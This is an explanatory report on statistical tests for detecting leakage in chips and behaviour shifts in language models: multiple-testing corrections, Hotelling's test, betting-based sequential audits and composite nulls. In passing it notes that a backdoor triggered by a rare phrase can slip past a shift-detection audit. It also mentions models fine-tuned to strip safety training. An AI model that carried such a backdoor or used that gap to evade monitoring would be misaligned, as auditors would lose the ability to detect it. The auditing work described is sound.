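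Azouaoui and colleagues recommend that evaluators begin with the strongest attacker they can simulate, who knows the design, chooses the keys and can switch off protections, and then estimate how much harder the attack becomes as they take each advantage away. Saarinen (2023), in *PQC Side-Channel Leakage Assessments in the Semiconductor Industry*, values leakage tests as a routine check during development, and his company runs them automatically. But he warns chip designers not to let them replace security analysis, because a team that works towards passing a test may produce a device that does little well beyond passing it.

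## False positives and differences that do not matter

A positive result can mislead an assessor in two ways. The assessor may have made so many comparisons that chance alone produced a difference. Or the difference may be real but irrelevant, like the effect of writing someone's initials with or without dots. More data won't reduce the first kind of error, whose rate depends on the threshold, but it makes the second kind more common, because with enough data even tiny differences become significant.

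### How false alarms multiply

If each of m independent tests has a false positive rate of α, the probability of at least one false positive among them is

1 − (1 − α)ᵐ

If m independent tests each have a false-alarm probability of α, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − α)^m. At a 5% threshold, that is 51% with 14 tests and 99.4% with 100. CrowdStrike compared 120 additions to DeepSeek-R1's system prompt with a basic version of the prompt. If none of the additions had any effect, a 5% threshold would still flag six on average.

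According to Whitnall and Oswald, the 2016 edition of ISO 17825 sets a 5% threshold (α) for the comparison at each moment in a trace and doesn't adjust it for the length of the trace. The standard relies on TVLA's rule that two experiments must agree. The probability that both give a false positive in the same direction at any one moment is α²/2, or 0.125%. Over m moments, the probability of at least one such coincidence is 1 − (1 − α²/2)ᵐ. This exceeds 50% before the trace reaches 600 readings, and it is 83% for the 1,400 readings of their ARM processor. Whitnall and Oswald conclude that a laboratory that followed the standard exactly would fail almost every device.

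The original TVLA threshold of 4.5 produces far fewer false alarms. Whitnall and Oswald treat it as an α of 0.00001, so the probability of a coinciding false alarm is about 0.005% for a trace of a million readings and becomes substantial only at around ten billion readings. Running all 897 tests of the 2011 procedure on a trace of 1,400 readings would involve about 1.26 million comparisons, and the probability would still be below one in ten thousand. Saarinen gives the threshold of the 2016 standard as 4.5, so that standard's false alarm rate depends on how one reads it.

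The threshold of 4.5 is safe for long traces only because of the second experiment. Ding, Zhang and colleagues, in *Towards Sound and Optimal Leakage Detection Procedure*, calculated how often a device with no leak would fail a single experiment. They also worked out how high the threshold must be to keep that rate at 1%:

| Readings in the trace | False alarms, threshold 4.5 | False alarms, threshold 5 | Threshold for 1% false alarms |
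|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.07% | 0.006% | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 0.06% | 4.4 |
| 10,000 | 6.6% | 0.6% | 4.9 |
| 100,000 | 50% | 5.6% | 5.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 44% | 5.7 |

Any fixed threshold eventually gives false positives as traces get longer, so Ding and colleagues raise it with the number of readings. The increase is small because large values of t rarely occur by chance. A trace 10,000 times as long needs a threshold of 5.7 instead of 3.9.

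### Two corrections on one list of p-values

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold α by the number of tests, m. The more lenient Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most kα/m, and reports the first k as differences.

Suppose an auditor compares a model's answers for six user names with its answers for no name, and gets these p-values:

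| Name | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| B | 0.011 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 |
| C | 0.027 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 |
| D | 0.030 | 0.0083 | 0.0333 |
| E | 0.048 | 0.0083 | 0.0417 |
| F | 0.620 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 |

The auditor would report five names without a correction, but only A with Bonferroni. With Benjamini-Hochberg, they would report A to D, because D is the last name whose p-value is within its limit. This includes C, even though C's p-value is slightly above C's limit.

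Bonferroni keeps the probability of even one false report at or below 5%. Benjamini-Hochberg limits the false discovery rate, the average share of reported differences that are false. An auditor who uses it to list names for further study accepts that a few may be false alarms.

Whitnall and Oswald argue that this second guarantee doesn't suit certification, where one reported leak is enough to fail a device. They simulated tests of a 1,400-reading trace with 30 real leaks. As the sample grew, Benjamini-Hochberg produced about as many false positives as the two-experiment rule did at a 5% threshold. Bonferroni kept false positives rare and had only slightly less power than the two-experiment rule.

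However, those false positives came from a device that does leak, so failing it was correct. If a device has no leaks, every reported leak is false, and Benjamini-Hochberg also keeps the probability of any report at 5%, at least when the tests are independent. The method's extra false alarms matter more to an engineer who has to find and repair each leak, or to an auditor who has to say which names a model treats differently.

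Correcting for multiple tests requires less extra data than one might expect. According to Whitnall and Oswald, with 5% error rates and a Bonferroni correction, detecting a single leak of 0.04 standard deviations among 100,000 moments takes about 110,000 traces, compared with 32,487 when testing only one moment. In the DeepSeek example, correcting for 120 additions would raise the number of answers per system prompt from about 680 to about 1,400.

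Both corrections judge each difference by its own p-value, so they can miss weak leaks even when there are many of them. Ding and colleagues recommend a statistic called Higher Criticism, which measures the excess of small p-values over the number expected by chance. If a device doesn't leak, about 100 of 10,000 p-values should fall below 0.01. If 210 do, the statistic is about 11, which exceeds their threshold of 10.1 for a 1% false alarm rate, even if none of the 210 stands out by itself. But this reasoning assumes that the tests are independent, and Whitnall and Oswald left a method of this kind out of their comparison because it depends so heavily on that assumption.

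### Readings that move together

Neighbouring readings in a power trace often rise and fall together, so the tests on them aren't independent. In the extreme case, every reading in a trace carries the same noise, and a thousand tests are equivalent to one. A threshold set to limit false alarms across a thousand independent tests is then much too strict.

Bronchain, Schneider and Standaert, in *Multi-Tuple Leakage Detection and the Dependent Signal Issue*, measured the effect in simulations. They generated 100,000 experiments with no leak, each with 4,000 traces, and aimed for a false alarm rate of 10%. They compared three tests. The usual one takes the largest t in the trace. The D-test adds up the squares of all the t values. Hotelling's T² test also combines all the readings, but takes into account how they vary together. The table shows the actual false alarm rates:

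| Test | Independent readings | Neighbours move together | Nearly all readings move together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest t | 9.9% | 5.1% | 1.8% |
| D-test | 10.1% | 23.6% | 23.7% |
| Hotelling's T² | 10.1% | 9.9% | 10.2% |

Dependence made the usual test too strict, with a false alarm rate of 1.8% rather than 10%. The stricter threshold also causes the test to miss real leaks, so a laboratory may pass a device that a properly calibrated test would fail. The D-test raised too many false alarms, because when many readings share the same noise, one chance fluctuation enters the sum many times.

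Only Hotelling's test kept to the intended false positive rate, but it requires a table of how each pair of readings varies together. Bronchain and colleagues could compute this table for about 1,000 readings at a time, but their hardware traces had 31,250. For longer traces, they suggest running several tests side by side, and they describe some of the resulting conclusions as heuristic.

Dependence between readings matters more on some devices than on others. Whitnall and Oswald ran their simulation once with the dependence they had measured on an ARM processor and once with independent readings, and the error rates barely differed.

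Tests on the same text can be dependent. If an auditor scores answers for politeness, length and sentiment, curt answers may get low scores on all three. The Bonferroni correction still limits the chance of any false positive, because it doesn't assume independence, but it is stricter than it needs to be.

### Hypotheses suggested by the data

An auditor can also make many comparisons without counting them. If they read a hundred answers, notice that one group seems gloomier, and then test those same answers for gloominess, they have in effect tested every pattern they might have noticed. No formula can correct for this, because nobody knows how many patterns there were. The usual remedy is to form the hypothesis on some of the data and test it on the rest.

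Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, automated this for free text. They compare a model with a modified version of itself, in these steps:

1. They sort prompts into groups by topic and have both models answer the same prompts.
2. They divide each group's prompts into two sets. All answers to a prompt stay in the same set, so near-identical answers can't appear in both.
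3. A language model reads pairs of answers from the first set, typically 20, and writes a short hypothesis about how the two models differ.
4. A second language model reads the hypothesis and single answers from the other set. It doesn't know which model wrote each answer, and it scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of the original model.
5. A rank test checks whether the original model's answers really score higher, and a Benjamini-Hochberg correction at 5% covers all the hypotheses from the same collection of prompts.

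They applied the method to three modifications. In the first, a small Llama model had learned from the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. In the second, the researchers edited ten facts in a model's weights. The third was a model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The table shows how many hypotheses passed, averaged over three runs:

| Prompts | Hypotheses tested | Reasoning training | Edited facts | Forgetting Harry Potter |
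|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements about personality and values | 135 | 108 | 41 | 0 |
| Openings of Wikipedia sentences | 50 | 25.3 | 37.3 | 10.0 |
| Questions about common misconceptions | 15 | 12.7 | 12.7 | 0.67 |

Some of the confirmed differences would have been hard to predict. The model with edited facts often drifted into the politics of Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union, probably because one of the edits concerned Tirana, the Albanian capital. A conventional test that checked only whether the model answered "yes" or "no" to the personality statements found almost no change.

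Pope and colleagues cite the zero in the last column as evidence that their method doesn't report differences that aren't there. The result is encouraging, since 135 uncorrected tests at 5% would produce about seven false positives. But the two models were not identical, so this was not a true control, and the method could have missed small differences. It rates each hypothesis by the probability that a random answer from the original model scores higher than a random answer from the modified one, which is 50% if the hypothesis is useless. With 400 judgements per hypothesis, a single real difference among the 135 hypotheses would need to reach about 60% to pass.

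The threshold also depends on the other results, because the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure requires weaker evidence for each hypothesis as more hypotheses pass. In the reasoning experiment, which used 120 judgements per hypothesis, a lone difference would have needed about 68% to pass, but because 108 hypotheses passed, about 59% was enough. The same evidence about a behaviour can therefore pass in one audit and fail in another.

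Another of their experiments comes closer to a test for hidden conditioning, because the model stayed the same. The researchers instructed one copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to adopt a personality, then compared its answers with those of an ordinary copy. They tried 36 personalities, with four runs each. On average, 34.6 of the 35 hypotheses from unrelated topics passed the test. However, a judging model matched a hypothesis to the instructed personality for only about 65% of the topics. The hypotheses for the other topics mostly described related but vaguer traits.

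A hypothesis that passes is therefore good evidence that the two sets of answers differ and that the description helps tell them apart, but weaker evidence that the description is accurate. Pope and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a hypothesis often combines several differences, some of which may not be real.

### Checking results as they arrive

Answers from a commercial model cost money, so an auditor may want to check the p-value after every batch and stop as soon as it falls below 5%. But each check adds another opportunity for a false positive. Five equally spaced checks raise the false positive rate from 5% to about 14%, and ten raise it to about 19%. The rate rises more slowly than it would with independent tests, because each check reuses the earlier data, but with unlimited checks a false positive is eventually certain.

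Fixing the sample size in advance avoids the problem, but Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026) point out in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* that a fixed budget can waste labels if the difference is large and run out before the evidence is conclusive if it is small. They instead use a test based on betting, which allows any number of checks.

The test measures evidence by the wealth of a bettor, who starts with 1 and bets against the null hypothesis before seeing each new observation. The bets are designed to be fair or unfavourable if the null hypothesis is true, so the bettor can't expect to profit in that case. A large gain is therefore evidence that the null hypothesis is false. To limit the false positive rate to α, the test rejects the null hypothesis when wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a rate of 5%.

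Ville's inequality guarantees that rate however often the assessor looks. Suppose the null hypothesis were true and the bettor still had more than a 5% chance of reaching 20 at some point. A bettor who stopped on reaching 20 would then end with more than the starting stake of 1 on average, an expected profit that the rules exclude.

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, use such a test to find out whether a model's behaviour has changed since an earlier evaluation. Both versions answer the same prompt, and a scoring program gives each answer a number between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. If b is the score of the old version's answer and b′ that of the new one, wealth changes according to

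new wealth = old wealth × (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′))

Here φ is a small neural network that learns from earlier prompts which scores are more typical of the old version. Its output lies between −½ and ½, so wealth can't become negative. Each bet is fixed before the new scores arrive, which serves the same purpose as held-out data.

If φ is 0.3 for the old version's answer and 0.1 for the new one's, wealth is multiplied by 1.2, and if the values are swapped, it is multiplied by 0.8. When the versions behave identically, both outcomes are equally likely and the average factor is 1. A win followed by a loss leaves 0.96 of the starting wealth, so a bettor who is only guessing usually loses money. A bettor who wins 70% of bets of this size will typically reach 20 times the starting wealth after about 50 prompts.

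For their main experiment, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three open models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families to remove their safety training. They saved ten versions of each model and tested whether toxicity scores revealed the change, using up to 2,000 prompts per test and 48 tests per version. The test detected the change almost 80% of the time even for the Llama versions that had changed least. It needed fewer prompts, often only hundreds, for versions that had changed more.

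The false-alarm experiment compared each original model with itself 24 times, using different random seeds. The false-alarm rate stayed below 5% for every model, which means at most one false alarm in 24 comparisons. With so few comparisons, the experiment is weaker evidence than the mathematical guarantee.

Richter and colleagues warn that the test isn't designed for very isolated changes, such as a backdoor that alters a model's behaviour only when a rare phrase appears.

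### RA Fisher and R.A. Fisher

A test can control false positives perfectly and still report differences that don't matter. Bronchain and colleagues note that a hardware test may correctly detect data that aren't secret or that attackers can't easily exploit.

Language models produce many such results because they react to small changes in wording. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, show this with a question about the statistician Ronald Fisher. They asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which could reply only "yes" or "no", two versions of the question:

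- "RA Fisher was a statistician. Was he great?"
- "R.A. Fisher was a statistician. Was he a great man?"

The model answered each version 168,700 times. It said "yes" 87.0% of the time to the first and 94.8% to the second, and the p-value was practically zero. The second version adds dots to the initials but also changes "great" to "a great man", so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the dots, although the paper's introduction presents it as their effect.

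The researchers call the difference statistically significant but not operationally significant, because most users would consider the questions equivalent. By the two-proportion formula, only about 350 answers to each version are needed to detect a gap of 7.8 percentage points 95% of the time.

That gap is almost as large as the 8.2-point difference between DeepSeek-R1's rates of insecure code with and without the Tibetan customer. This doesn't explain away CrowdStrike's result, which came from another model and averaged over 50 tasks instead of one question. But an auditor needs to know how much a model's answers vary when only harmless details change, because a difference between two names might otherwise reflect only the model's general sensitivity to wording.

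### A null hypothesis made of harmless rewordings

Acharyya and colleagues account for this sensitivity in the null hypothesis. In an ordinary test, the null hypothesis is that two questions have exactly the same "yes" rate. Their test uses a set of rewordings that the user considers equivalent to the original question, each with its own "yes" rate. The null hypothesis is that the new question's rate falls within the range of the rewordings' rates. Statisticians call this a composite null because many rates satisfy it.

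The auditor doesn't know the rewordings' true rates and has to estimate them. The procedure draws m rewordings at random, asks each of them and the new question r times, and calculates

T = the smallest gap between the new question's "yes" rate and that of any sampled rewording

The test reports a difference if T is larger than a margin ε. A small pilot sample gives a rough estimate of the range. The procedure then chooses m, r and ε to maximize power within the auditor's budget and false positive limit.

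For the Fisher question, the researchers made 72 versions by varying the title, the form of the name, the verb and the profession. They then tested three new questions, one that only added dots to the initials, one that called Fisher a geneticist, and one that called him a eugenicist. The test rarely flagged the dots and readily detected the change to "eugenicist". Detecting the change to "geneticist", which changed the rate less, required many samples.

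The method loses power because it counts any effect within the range of the rewordings as harmless by definition, and because the margin makes it miss some effects outside that range. In one run with a budget of five million answers, the estimated range was 89.8% to 100% and the margin was 8.5 points, so the new question's rate had to differ from that of every sampled rewording by more than 8.5 points to be flagged. Adding rewordings without adding answers per rewording reduces power further, because one of the estimates is more likely to be close to the new question's rate by chance.

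The experiment also used far more data than an ordinary audit would. The researchers needed at least two million answers to guarantee a false positive rate of 10%. The whole experiment used more than 20 million, which took about 100 hours on one graphics processor and cost about $200. That is affordable for one-word answers from a small open model, but long answers from a commercial model would cost far more.

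The guarantee holds only for large samples, and it assumes that the rewordings' rates are spread evenly over their range, which they were not in the Fisher experiment. The mathematical analysis also covers only yes-or-no answers, where one number describes the whole output distribution. Acharyya and colleagues state the problem for embeddings of longer answers but don't solve it.

### Setting a tolerance

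Richter and colleagues handle irrelevant differences with a numerical tolerance instead of a list of rewordings. Their null hypothesis allows the two versions' score distributions to differ by up to this tolerance, also called ε. The distance between the distributions is the largest average difference between their scores that any permitted network φ can detect. To allow for the tolerance, the test divides every factor in the wealth rule by e^ε, so a bettor can profit only if the difference is large enough to offset the division.

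A distance of 0.01 means little to most people, so the researchers looked for natural yardsticks. They measured three:

- 0.0038, the distance in toxicity between Llama 3 and the same model with different settings for random sampling
- 0.0072, the distance in translation quality between Llama 3 with a plain request and with worked examples in the prompt
- 0.076, the distance in toxicity between Llama 3 and a version that other developers had trained to refuse less often

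The choice of tolerance largely determines whether the test flags a difference. The researchers trained Llama 3 further on five sets of tasks that were not meant to affect toxicity, and toxicity rose each time. With a tolerance of 0.0038, the test flagged all five models in every run. It flagged them less often as the tolerance increased towards 0.076. In the translation experiment, with a tolerance of 0.0072, the test distinguished Llama 3 from a specialised multilingual model in nearly every run after 100 samples.

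Like the composite null, the first two yardsticks measure how much behaviour shifts when someone makes a change they consider acceptable. Richter and colleagues use one such change at a time, which takes much less work to measure than the many that Acharyya and colleagues sample, but a single change may not be typical. The tolerance also works for any behaviour that a program can score, including long texts, whereas the composite null works only for yes-or-no answers.

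Neither test can confirm that a difference is small enough to ignore. If wealth never reaches 20, the change may lie within the tolerance, or the auditor may have stopped too early. Zhou and colleagues address this for a model's accuracy with three possible verdicts: improved, worsened and negligible. To declare a change negligible, their procedure must reject both the hypothesis that accuracy rose by at least the tolerance and the hypothesis that it fell by at least that much. If the evidence supports none of the three verdicts, the procedure continues or ends without a decision. The wealth from each bet must reach 2/α instead of 1/α, which keeps the overall probability of a wrong verdict at or below α.

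All three methods leave the assessor to decide what is harmless. Acharyya and colleagues counted "biostatistician" as equivalent to "statistician" and "Professor" as an irrelevant addition, although a title might reasonably influence an answer about someone's greatness. Accepting more rewordings as harmless widens the range and allows larger effects to pass. Richter and colleagues' tolerance applies equally to falls and rises in toxicity, so someone has to check the scores to see whether a change is an improvement.

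The variation among harmless rewordings may also be the wrong standard for judging a hidden variable. Suppose the true "yes" rates for the Fisher rewordings range from 89.8% to 100%, and a user's name lowers the rate from 98% to 92% whatever the wording. Both rates lie within the range, so the effect counts as harmless under the composite null. An auditor concerned with discrimination might disagree, because the name lowers the rate on every question, whereas the effects of wording partly cancel out as the user's wording changes from one question to the next.
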